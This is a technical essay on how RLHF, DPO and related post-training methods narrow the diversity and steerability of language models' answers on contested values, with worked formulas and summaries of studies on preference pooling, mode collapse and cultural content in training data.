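Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to someone. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises American students on paying for college. Most of its users are wealthy and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users find the information slightly annoying and lose 1 unit of benefit each, while the other 20% gain 10 units each. Mentioning the grant benefits users by 1.2 units on average, but answers that mention it lose 80% of the comparisons. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. They also note that giving less weight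 to strong feelings has an advantage, because favouring the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous.

Pooling does little harm when judges disagree only because of random errors. If those errors are of the same kind for every answer, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. Context also stops being hidden once a user states it, because the prompt is part of the reward model's input. The reward model can learn to give a high score to an answer that recommends moving in when a user writes that caring for parents at home is a duty in her family. Pooling therefore mainly threatens the language model's defaults. It also threatens steerability if few prompts in the data state a perspective, or if judges ignore the perspective stated. Both theoretical papers propose training methods that keep more information about disagreement.

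### A taste for familiar text

Judges who disagree about family duty may still share a preference for familiar writing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They cite research in psychology showing that people like things they have seen before and find easily read text more believable. Their model of the reward is:

r = true usefulness + α × ln(probability of the answer under a base model) + noise

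A base model has learned which text is common, so the probability it assigns to an answer serves as a proxy for the answer's familiarity. If α is above 0, judges prefer the more typical of two equally useful answers.

To separate familiarity from correctness, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset whose answers are rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and calculated each answer's average log-probability per token under two large base models. They then tested whether the difference in log-probability predicted which answer was rated more helpful.

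Judges tended to favour the more typical answer. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. Each standard deviation by which an answer was more typical than its rival multiplied its odds of winning by 1.42 to 1.47. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival. This is a moderate effect, and individual judges often preferred the less typical answer.

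Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may also be more probable under a base model. Some of the measured bias could therefore be a reasonable preference for better writing. The study also didn't test whether judges chose answers because they were familiar to them.

A judge's sense of what is normal comes from life experience, so it can differ from what is typical in the base model's corpus. Advice that the youngest son should take over the family home may be ordinary to a judge in Ulaanbaatar, although it is rare in English web text. Judges who grew up with the books and websites in the corpus are more likely to find normal what is common in it. Collecting more comparisons from the same panel would not help, since Skobelev and colleagues note that typicality bias and the effects of pooling persist however large the dataset gets.

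### AI judges and written principles

AI judges cost less than people and can apply the same instructions millions of times, but they may also favour typical text, as people do. In a rougher test that didn't control for correctness, *Verbalized Sampling* measured how often five smaller base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The models did so for 51.6% to 56.4% of pairs in a set of summaries judged by people, and for 57.5% to 60.2% of pairs in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 judged. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4 is more biased than people, but it gives no reason to think that replacing people removes the bias.

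Jiang and colleagues tested AI judges on questions with many good answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs, and people often disagreed. Scores from reward models and AI judges matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed, or when the answers were about equally good. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because removing the obviously good and bad answers lowers almost any correlation. The paper doesn't compare each person's ratings with the average of the other 24, which would show whether people also do worse on these items.

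The average rating is also a doubtful target for an AI judge when people disagree about an answer. If half the people rating an answer give it 5 out of 5 and half give it 1, an AI judge that predicts a 3 matches the average but not anyone's actual rating. AI judges can recognise particular values when asked to. Depending on the language and value scale, GPT-4o agreed with 80% to 91% of the labels that Zhang, Milli and colleagues gave to the answers they had selected for their survey. A developer could therefore use an AI judge to apply several values, but asking only which answer is "better" leaves the choice of values to the judge.

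Written principles make that choice more transparent. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers according to a written list of principles. Outsiders can read such a list and object to it, which they can't do with the unstated tastes of 115 judges. But people may agree only on principles that leave contested questions unresolved. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated the importance of various qualities in a model from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with fairly little disagreement. Matching the user's values averaged 54, and opinions varied widely. A list that covered only accuracy and politeness would leave the AI judge to decide contested questions, such as what children owe their parents.

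The best argument for consistent guidelines is reliability. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) that developers narrow a model's behaviour on purpose, to make good answers dependable and bad ones rare. They add that a narrow default is a useful fallback when the model knows nothing about the user, as long as the user can override it. For example, an assistant might suggest recipes with meat by default but should stop once it learns the user is vegan.

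Siththaranjan and colleagues provide some evidence that mixed guidelines can make reward models more likely to favour harmful answers. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. A model trained only on judgements about harm scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases. For a model trained on judgements about both harm and helpfulness, without labels to tell them apart, the figure was 25.1%. But the model trained only on harm was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers.

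This case for consistency is strongest on questions where judges should agree, such as whether a dose is safe or whether an answer helps someone build a weapon. Guidelines can also make judges agree about family duty, but that agreement would show only that they had followed the instructions. A developer can apply strict rules to accuracy and safety and still record each judge's own choice, with some information about the judge, on questions where families reasonably differ.

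## Preference optimisation: how small majorities become near-certainties

Preference optimisation makes high-scoring answers more probable. Even if the scores perfectly reflect the judges' opinions, the trained model may not give each answer as often as the judges would choose it.

### Reward and the KL penalty

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, and π(y) its probability after training. The starting model is usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. Standard RLHF looks for the π that maximises:

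J(π) = average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), is 0 when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. A larger β shrinks the penalty, so the model can move further from π₀ for the same gain in reward. Many papers put β in front of the penalty instead, so their β of 0.001 corresponds to a β of 1,000 in this notation.

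The best possible π has a simple form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward and Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(β r(y)) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing the objective in terms of π* gives J(π) = (1/β) × [ln Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]. Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this solution, which language model researchers largely rediscovered, to work on control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s.

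Suppose that judges prefer "move in with your parents" to "live apart" in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in reward is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. Training then multiplies the starting model's odds of recommending moving in by exp(0.20β), which is the same as (55/45)^β. The table gives the share of replies that recommend moving in afterwards:

| Share before training | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
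|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 80% | 83% | 97% | 99.5% |

If the model starts out recommending each option equally often, it reproduces the judges' split at β = 1 but recommends the majority's choice 98% of the time at β = 20, even though the judges' opinions are the same in both cases. If it started out recommending moving in only 20% of the time, a β of 20 would still raise that to 93%.

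Values of β from different studies aren't directly comparable, because the product of β and the reward gap determines the result. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as doubling β.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a model virtually disregards a minority's preferences. In its simplest example, which has no KL penalty, 51% of judges prefer one answer. The average reward is then highest when the model always gives that answer, because the other answer earns slightly less.

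A KL penalty prevents this, but it ties the result to a starting model whose preferences may be nothing like the judges'. Xiao and colleagues stress that this bias toward the starting model remains even if the reward model represents the judges' preferences perfectly. A better reward model might, however, fix the problem that Chakraborty and colleagues had blamed, which is the use of a single reward for several groups.

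Xiao and colleagues propose an alternative called preference matching, in which the model gives each answer with probability exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r). In the example, that would be 55/45 regardless of the starting model. They prove that replacing the KL penalty with a bonus of −ln π(y) for each answer achieves this. No other bonus or penalty works, apart from variants that leave the optimum unchanged. The average of −ln π(y) is the entropy of the model's answers, so the bonus rewards variety. Standard RLHF gives the same result if β is 1 and the starting model gives every answer the same probability.

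With real text, however, the starting model also keeps the answers readable. Most possible sequences of tokens are gibberish, and an entropy bonus encourages the model to produce some of them. When Xiao and colleagues applied their method directly to a small model, OPT-1.3B, its perplexity was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model chooses between at each step, and a low value usually means natural text. They therefore limited the bonus to plausible text and heavily penalised the rest. This version reduced the divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

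A substantial divergence remained in both cases, and the target was the reward model's pooled preferences, not those of any group of people. Matching also applies to individual answers rather than the views they express, so if people can express one view in twice as many equally good ways as another, a perfectly matched model will express the first view twice as often.

### Is the objective itself to blame?

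GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what a perfectly trained model would look like, with unlimited computing power and no errors in optimisation. For any two answers a and b, the solution gives:

ln(π*(a)/π*(b)) = ln(π₀(a)/π₀(b)) + β × (r(a) − r(b))

When the rewards differ, the last term can easily dominate. At a β of 1,000, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a gap of 0.1 makes the better answer e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely as a rival that started out equally likely. Better training would only bring the model closer to this narrow target.

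When the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the ratio stays the same for any value of β. If the starting model gives one good answer 99 times as often as another, so will the trained model. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they want every good answer to end up with a high probability. The paper's title therefore covers two problems, but preference optimisation causes a loss of diversity only in the first, where small reward gaps grow into large differences in probability. In the second, answers that were already rare stay rare.

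The 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes probability that "concentrates on a single high-reward region", where the earlier version called the target "unimodal", or single-peaked. The later wording is more accurate because the other answers never vanish completely. If the starting model gives every possible answer some probability, the solution does too, since exp(β r(y)) is always above zero. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use this to argue that a KL penalty helps to avoid mode collapse.

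This guarantee is correct but offers little protection in practice. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and judges split 55/45, the minority's answer would appear about once in 23,000 replies at β = 50. At β = 1,000, its probability would be about 10^−87. The guarantee ensures that this probability is never zero, but a user who asks the question neutrally would almost never see the answer.

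### DPO and one-sided labels

DPO aims for the same solution without a separate reward model. Rearranging the solution gives r(y) = (1/β) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant, so the change in an answer's probability can stand in for its reward. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is:

L = −ln σ((1/β) × [ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))])

The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning. If 55 comparisons favour moving in and 45 favour living apart, the loss is lowest when the odds have changed by a factor of exp(0.20β), the same factor as in RLHF.

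If every comparison favours moving in, the loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows. The model then keeps moving towards certainty throughout training, unless training on other prompts counteracts this. Unanimous labels are common because most prompts in preference datasets have only one judge.

### Checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) points out that reward alone can't distinguish a model that produces a hundred different correct solutions from one that repeats a single solution, since both score 1. A KL penalty breaks the tie, and as β grows, the solution approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of its correct answers unchanged.

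In theory, this kind of training should preserve all the variety worth keeping. In practice, Dymetman notes, models trained this way often find fewer solutions over many attempts, sometimes fewer than the base model. He attributes this to models being unable to represent the filtered distribution exactly, so that they can only approximate it. When the penalty is weak, a small gain in accuracy then outweighs a large loss of variety.

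He illustrates this with five possible answers, three of them correct. One candidate model keeps the correct answers in their original proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but gives the same correct answer in 88% of its replies. If the objective is applied to his figures, the second model scores higher once β passes about 16. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) explores training objectives that instead reward coverage of the filtered distribution, but these can leave more probability on wrong answers.

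*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward itself. In the paper's simplified model of training, each answer gets a push equal to its current probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 20% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.5, and A and B each have an advantage of 0.5. A gets a push of 0.15 and B gets only 0.10, so A's lead grows even though B is just as good.

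Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, which is too strong. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. The pull toward collapse also weakens as wrong answers become rarer. With a KL penalty, the best solution keeps A and B in their original ratio. Their account therefore matters most for training without a KL penalty, such as Olmo 3 Think's, and for training that stops well before reaching that solution.

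GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave both the same reward. With equal rewards, the ideal solution would preserve the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Yet in all but one of the ordinary runs, across a range of penalties, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model had favoured. Unless the starting model already said "1" nearly every time, training narrowed the answers more than the formula predicts, which suggests that the ideal solution doesn't fully explain the narrowing.

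One remedy is to give rarer good answers a slightly higher reward, just enough to cancel their low starting probability. If the starting model says "1" 90% of the time and "2" 10% of the time, then at β = 1,000 a bonus of ln(9)/1,000, or about 0.002, makes them equally likely. With this change, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. On open-ended chat prompts, it raised the average number of functionally distinct replies from 4.0 before training to between 4.1 and 4.6, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it slightly. But diversity in meaning, measured with embeddings, fell under every method. The change makes all answers above a chosen quality threshold equally likely, so on a contested question it would not reproduce the judges' split.

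Two developers who report the same β may still be constraining their models by different amounts. Software can't compute the KL penalty exactly for long texts, so it estimates the penalty from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined four common ways of doing this in *A Comedy of Estimators*. Only one pushes the model in the right direction on average, and another has no effect on average. The version used in GRPO, a popular algorithm for reasoning models, is biased and doesn't optimise the intended objective.

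### Training towards one side of a value

The theory concerns default answers to a fixed prompt. Dierking and colleagues tested whether pressure towards one view also makes a model worse at adopting another view on request. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday questions that each offer two reasonable actions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The two actions represent opposite ends of one of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, or acceptance of hierarchy versus a preference for equal say.

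The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each pole of each dimension, which made twelve copies per model and method. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They excluded from training all questions about work and family and a third of the questions on other topics.

They then tested each copy in three ways. In the default test, they asked a question without mentioning a perspective. In the steerability test, they described a pole and told the model to answer accordingly. They counted a question only if the model followed the instructions for both poles. In the recognition test, they asked the model which of the two actions matched the description, again for both poles.

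After supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 chose the trained pole on nearly every unseen question. Steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%, and recognition fell from 76% to 11%. When steering failed, the models chose the trained pole's action regardless of which pole the instruction described. The effects were almost as strong in the two domains left out of training, where the default rate of choosing the trained pole reached 99% and steerability fell to about 1%. A model could learn to favour individual choice from questions about education and lifestyle, then apply that preference to questions about families.

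DPO most clearly separated the loss of varied defaults from the loss of steerability and recognition. The trained pole dominated GPT-4.1 mini's defaults at every β from 0.5 to 20, which fits the mathematics, since every preference pair favoured the same pole. At β = 0.5, steerability and recognition stayed above 80%, so the model could still take the other side when asked despite its nearly uniform default. At β = 20, both fell below 25%.

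In the RLHF runs, the trained pole won 52% of default questions at β = 5, 69% at β = 20 and 92% at β = 1,000. Steerability and recognition fell during training at every β, and faster at higher ones. These scores are less reliable than those from supervised fine-tuning, because the test compared the probabilities of the letters A and B, and after RLHF the models gave the two letters a combined probability of less than half on average. The KL penalty in these runs also covered only the relative probabilities of the two printed actions, so it did little to stop the models' other text from changing. Each setting had only one run per copy, so the differences between neighbouring values of β may be partly due to chance.

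### Disagreement among the judges

Dierking and colleagues also simulated disagreement among judges by training reward models on data in which 25% or 45% of the questions, chosen at random, had a label favouring the opposite pole. With a 75/25 split, the reward models still scored the majority's answer higher on most questions, including new ones. At β = 1,000, the trained pole won 93% of default questions, about the same as with unanimous judges.

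With a 55/45 split, the trained pole won 70%. The reward gaps in these runs were at most about 0.01, far below the 0.20 in the worked example, probably because the researchers trained each reward model for only about seven steps. A gap of 0.01 at β = 1,000 has the same effect as a gap of 0.20 at β = 50, so strong pressure could still turn a tiny preference into near-certainty.

The 70% figure is the share of questions on which the majority's answer was more probable, not the share of replies to each question that gave the majority's view. The reward models preferred the majority's side on roughly two-thirds of the unseen questions. The language model may therefore have been close to certain on many individual questions, favouring the majority on some and the minority on others. In that case, a user who repeated a question would keep getting the same side's view.

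### From multiple choice to free-form answers

Training used only multiple-choice questions, but the shift in defaults carried over to answers the models wrote in their own words. Another model rated these from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full agreement with the trained pole. The average rating of Llama 3.1's default answers rose from 4.0 to 6.1 after supervised fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned models remained much more steerable in this format. When told to argue for the opposing pole, they scored 5.1 for following the instruction, down from 6.3 before training but still on the requested side of neutral. In the multiple-choice test, the same models almost never chose that pole's action. Using only a multiple-choice test would therefore have greatly exaggerated how much steerability they had lost.

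After RLHF, the models' free-form defaults moved further towards the trained pole as β rose, but their loss of steerability unexpectedly depended on the length of training. If anything, the models under the weakest pressure were the hardest to steer, with an average instruction-following score of 4.3 at β = 10, compared with 5.4 at β = 1,000. Since the penalty didn't restrain most of the models' text, this may reflect general damage rather than a stronger preference for one value. It is still evidence against assuming that changing β has a simple, predictable effect on steerability.

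### Repair through recognition

When the model failed to follow an instruction, it had usually also failed to recognise which action matched the requested view. Less often, it recognised the right action but chose the other one. To try to fix this, Dierking and colleagues trained the fine-tuned Llama models solely to identify which action expressed a given pole, using examples for both poles.

Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models still chose the trained pole by default on 90% of questions. The improvement extended to work and family, and free-form steerability rose slightly above its original level. However, the default was less stable in the copy trained towards short-term orientation, where the trained pole's share fell to 35%. Some copies also produced many unusable free-form answers afterwards.

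The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the gain may have come from practice on a closely related task. The experiment also doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability. But steerability passed 90% after a few updates, even in domains absent from training, which suggests that the models still had some knowledge of the opposing view but had lost access to it. Developers may also be able to restore steerability without giving up a default they chose deliberately.

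### What a one-sided signal leaves out

Dierking and colleagues did not intend these experiments to describe deployed assistants. Each copy was trained on a few hundred questions about one dimension, over three passes, and the favoured answer nearly always came from the same pole. A commercial model learns from many kinds of data at once. The answers in its preference pairs often differ in style and accuracy but take the same side on values, as Bhatia and colleagues found, and different datasets may favour different sides. Its training also includes requests to adopt a stated perspective or role, which give it practice at being steered that the copies never had, even during the repair.

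GPT-4.1 mini was already a commercial assistant before the experiment began, yet it was highly steerable towards both poles. Its ordinary post-training had evidently not destroyed its ability to follow clear instructions on two-option questions like these. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues tested released models using examples of a person's answers instead of stated principles. The damage they measured was also much milder than a fall from 88% to 0.9%.

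The experiments are more relevant to values on which a developer's data consistently favour one side, intentionally or not. Such a lean is hard to detect in existing data. Dierking and colleagues considered using the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets but rejected them, partly because neither has labels for the perspective each answer expresses.

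## Measurements that follow diversity from stage to stage

Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained models towards one side of a value. To learn what ordinary training does, researchers compare its stages. Some examine the data that developers use at each stage to see what a model could learn from it. Others sample replies from checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, to see what the model learned to do.

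### Cultural content in the training data

Sahu and colleagues had Command A, a language model from Cohere, tag 5.6 million samples from ten datasets by subject, task, location and cultural content, while a separate program identified the language. They counted a sample as cultural if it fell under knowledge, preference, dynamics or bias, or if it referred to a culture only in passing, such as an arithmetic problem about the cost of a wedding in India in rupees. A sample did not count as cultural just because it was written in French.

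The cultural share was 65% in CulturaX, a multilingual web corpus for pretraining, and 12% in Dolci Instruct SFT, a fine-tuning dataset from the Olmo 3 project. It was 18% in UltraFeedback, which developers use for preference optimisation, and 0.8% in OpenThoughts, a set of problems for teaching models to reason. Sahu and colleagues describe a "consistent decline" through the stages, but the share rose between Dolci and UltraFeedback.

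The mix of subjects explains the rise. Mathematics makes up 42% of the Dolci prompts they tagged and only 4% of UltraFeedback's, and mathematics problems seldom mention anything cultural. Within seven of the eleven subject areas, the cultural share fell from Dolci to UltraFeedback. The table gives the percentage of cultural samples in some of the larger or more relevant areas:

| Subject | CulturaX | Dolci | UltraFeedback | OpenThoughts |
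|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and arts | 88 | 49 | 36 | 26 |
| Social sciences | 87 | 39 | 32 | 22 |
| Law | 58 | 21 | 15 | 0 |
| Medicine | 30 | 6 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Mathematics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| General | 74 | 28 | 30 | 8 |
| All subjects | 65 | 12 | 18 | 0.8 |

OpenThoughts has too few prompts in humanities and arts (73), social sciences (205) and law (15) for its figures on those subjects to mean much.

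Mathematics also explains part, but not all, of the drop from 65% to 12%. If Dolci had CulturaX's mix of subjects but kept its own share of cultural prompts within each subject, about 26% of its prompts would be cultural.

Some of the remaining drop probably comes from how Sahu and colleagues counted. They tagged whole documents of up to 5,000 tokens in CulturaX, but only the users' prompts in the later datasets. A long web page is much more likely to mention a festival or a local politician than a one-line request. They reason that any adequate answer to a prompt with cultural content will also have cultural content, but an answer can express cultural values even when the prompt mentions none. For example, a question about moving in with one's ageing parents could easily count as non-cultural because it names no place or custom, yet almost any answer expresses a view of family duty.

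The tags are also uncertain. The human annotators often disagreed about culture, and Command A's agreement with their majority ranged from 0.11 in Traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In English it was 0.27. The annotators checked only short prompts from one dataset, so the accuracy of the tags on web pages is unknown. Errors of this size are unlikely to produce the whole gap between 65% and 12%, but they make the difference between 12% and 18% hard to interpret.

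No single model was trained on all four datasets in this order, so the percentages describe popular kinds of data at each stage. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on English web pages, not CulturaX, and its preference pairs did not come from UltraFeedback. The CulturaX sample contained up to 100,000 English documents and 10,000 in each other language, so only about an eighth of it was English. The researchers also left out Dolci's code and tool-use sections, which probably makes that dataset look more cultural than it is.

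### Places and languages

A few places account for much of the cultural content. India was the most frequent location in both CulturaX and Dolci. CulturaX's fifty most frequent locations included only one each from Africa, North America and South America. This is partly because the sample took the same number of documents from each language, which favours regions where most countries have their own language. Dolci covered a wider range of places but still had little from South America, and it had far fewer cultural samples in total.

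The imbalance also exists within languages. Of the Spanish-language cultural samples with a known location, 31.5% concerned Spain and 13.5% concerned Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. The English-language shares were 18.1% for the United States, 8.3% for India and 4.5% for the United Kingdom. A model trained on a lot of Spanish text may therefore still learn more about Spain than about Mexico.

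Sahu and colleagues also tested whether adding languages to a dataset adds cultural content. Starting with English, they added each dataset's other languages one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. The number of places mentioned kept growing, but the share of cultural content soon stopped rising. Translation makes this worse, because a translated text, such as a mathematics problem about apples put into Swahili, keeps its original subject matter.

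The way developers collect prompts seems to matter more. In the Aya dataset, for which a multilingual community wrote new prompts, 68% of samples were cultural. Although PRISM is almost entirely in English, its share was 50% because its designers asked people about their values and controversies in their communities. In ShareLM, a collection of real, user-donated conversations, the share was 24%. That is twice Dolci's share, so the fine-tuning data seem to contain cultural questions less often than users ask them.

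Even a perfect count of cultural prompts would not show what a model forgets. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much cultural text a model needs, or how much later stages overwrite what it learned in pretraining. Most of the cultural samples contained facts or passing references, so the count is also a poor measure of the range of values in the data.

### Three training routes for Olmo 3

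Karouzos and colleagues measured outputs. They took 13 Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters each and collected 16 replies to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from news summaries and programming to questions about contested values. One of the 13 is the base model. The other 12 come from three training routes:

- Think learns from the reasoning and answers of two teacher models, then goes through DPO and reinforcement learning.
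- Instruct starts from the fine-tuned Think model. Developers fine-tune it again on about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including several GPT models, without the written-out reasoning. It then goes through its own DPO and reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero skips fine-tuning and DPO. Developers apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model, and they released six versions with different rewards.

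The main measure is the mean pairwise distance between the embeddings of replies to one prompt. The table gives the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's distance:

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

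Because every figure uses the base model's distance as its unit, the changes add up by construction and do not show whether losses multiply.

Instruct's −38 is relative to the base model, but its training began from the fine-tuned Think model, which retained only 38% of the base model's diversity. The second round of fine-tuning therefore raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. Later training can evidently make a model's replies more varied again, but an average distance can't show whether the model regained the same ideas it had lost.

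Both routes use the same sequence of methods, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data determines the stage at which diversity falls. They attribute Think's sharp early drop to its reliance on two teachers. This is plausible and fits the evidence that a fine-tuned model's range approaches that of whoever wrote its examples. But the two routes also differ in their starting points and in whether the examples include reasoning. Training two models that differ only in the number of teachers would test the explanation more cleanly.

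They explain DPO's small effect on Think in a similar way, arguing that fine-tuning had left little variety to remove. But the preference data also differed, because the Instruct set added longer conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged.

The paper describes Instruct as collapsing at DPO, but on average Instruct lost more diversity in fine-tuning than in DPO. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. DPO caused most of the loss in summarising and in predicting the output of code. On school mathematics, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

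### Prompts about values

The results on 500 prompts from PRISM are the most relevant to values. Think lost 75 points at fine-tuning and another 3 at DPO, then regained 1 in reinforcement learning. Instruct was 65 points below the base model after fine-tuning, then lost another 11 at DPO and 1 in reinforcement learning. Each finished model retained 22% of the base model's diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues say Think got this result because its two teachers could not represent the range of perspectives that such questions need. But Instruct was trained on a wider set of sources and finished with the same 22%. More teachers may have slowed the loss of diversity, but the finished model was no more varied on these prompts.

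A 78% fall in distance does not necessarily mean a 78% loss of views. PRISM's participants could write about anything they liked in a third of their conversations, so many prompts are not about contested subjects. A base model also tends to wander off the subject when given a chat prompt, which increases the distance between its replies. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred Think's replies to the base model's in 94% of comparisons. Some of the fall may also come from longer replies that each cover several options, as Lake and colleagues argue.

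Contradiction scores roughly measure whether replies take different positions. A score above 1 means that the replies contradict each other on balance. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. The researchers interpret Instruct's score as a loss of variety in stance as well as in phrasing. However, all three scores are close to 1, and an answer about a recipe can affect the average as much as an answer about abortion.

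RL-Zero kept far more of the base model's diversity, 95% on PRISM, but this seems to be largely because training changed it so little. The same judge preferred its replies to the base model's in only 52% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the version, where 50% would mean no preference. On school mathematics, most versions answered 50% to 61% of problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. The type of reward also had some effect, since the version rewarded for following formatting instructions retained 99% of the diversity on average and one rewarded for working code retained 88%.

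### Switching off the reasoning

Think's written-out reasoning might push every reply towards the same conclusion. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, so that the model went straight to its answer. In every condition, they measured only the final answers.

Suppressing reasoning barely changed the distance on PRISM, which went from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model. The distance hardly changed on mathematics either, while accuracy fell by 18 to 32 points depending on the test. The researchers conclude that suppressing reasoning recovers no diversity on any task, and that the loss of diversity lies in the model's weights rather than in the reasoning format.

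Their own scores contradict the second claim for summaries. Without reasoning, the distance between summaries rose from 0.161 to 0.323 for Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 for news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Quality also fell, with the judge preferring the model's news summaries to the reference summaries in 50% of cases, down from 98%. Much of the extra variety may therefore come from bad summarising.

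The test is also unusual for the model, because it was fine-tuned to reason before answering. The test shows that users can't restore a range of views on PRISM questions just by switching the reasoning off, but it leaves open whether the reasoning considers views that the final answer omits.

### Removing errors or narrowing good answers

For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance between all replies and then between only the correct ones, to separate diversity lost through the removal of errors from real narrowing.

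On school mathematics, the distance between all replies fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for Think, a drop of 0.121. Among correct replies it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. About 70% of the loss is therefore narrowing among correct replies, and the remaining 30% comes from the removal of wrong answers.

The figures in the paper's summary are somewhat different. There, real narrowing accounts for 83% of the drop on instructions with checkable requirements, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% in one programming test and less than 10% in another. The detailed scores for the finished Think model imply about 65% in the first programming test, rather than 38%. The exact split is therefore uncertain, but the tasks rank in the same order with either set of figures.

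The result undermines both simple accounts of post-training. Quality control explains nearly all the diversity loss in one programming test, but most of the loss in instruction following remains after failed replies are removed. However, a reply to an instruction counts as correct if it meets a requirement such as a word limit, so dull or confused replies can pass too. Some of the remaining loss may therefore still be an improvement in quality.

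PRISM has no answer key, so the researchers could not make this split for the prompts where it matters most. Their results on mathematics can't substitute for the missing split, because a model may lose alternative correct proofs for different reasons than it loses alternative reasonable views of filial duty.

### Which solutions gain and which lose

*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) counts how often models mention particular solutions to climate change, so it can identify which ideas disappeared, unlike a distance measure. It compares base and post-trained models from eight families: Olmo 3, Llama 3, Mistral, Apertus, and two generations each of Gemma and Qwen. Each family is represented by a base model and a post-trained model of about 8 billion parameters, plus a larger post-trained one.

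Each model answered 64 versions of one request, 50 times each. A typical version asked for the most promising concrete solution to the climate crisis in one sentence. GPT-5 mini extracted the key terms from the replies. The researchers grouped a sample of these terms by hand into 48 topics, and software assigned the rest to the nearest topic. In a manual check, 89% of the assignments were correct. A statistical model estimated how post-training and model size changed the odds of each topic, allowing for differences between model families and between wordings of the request.

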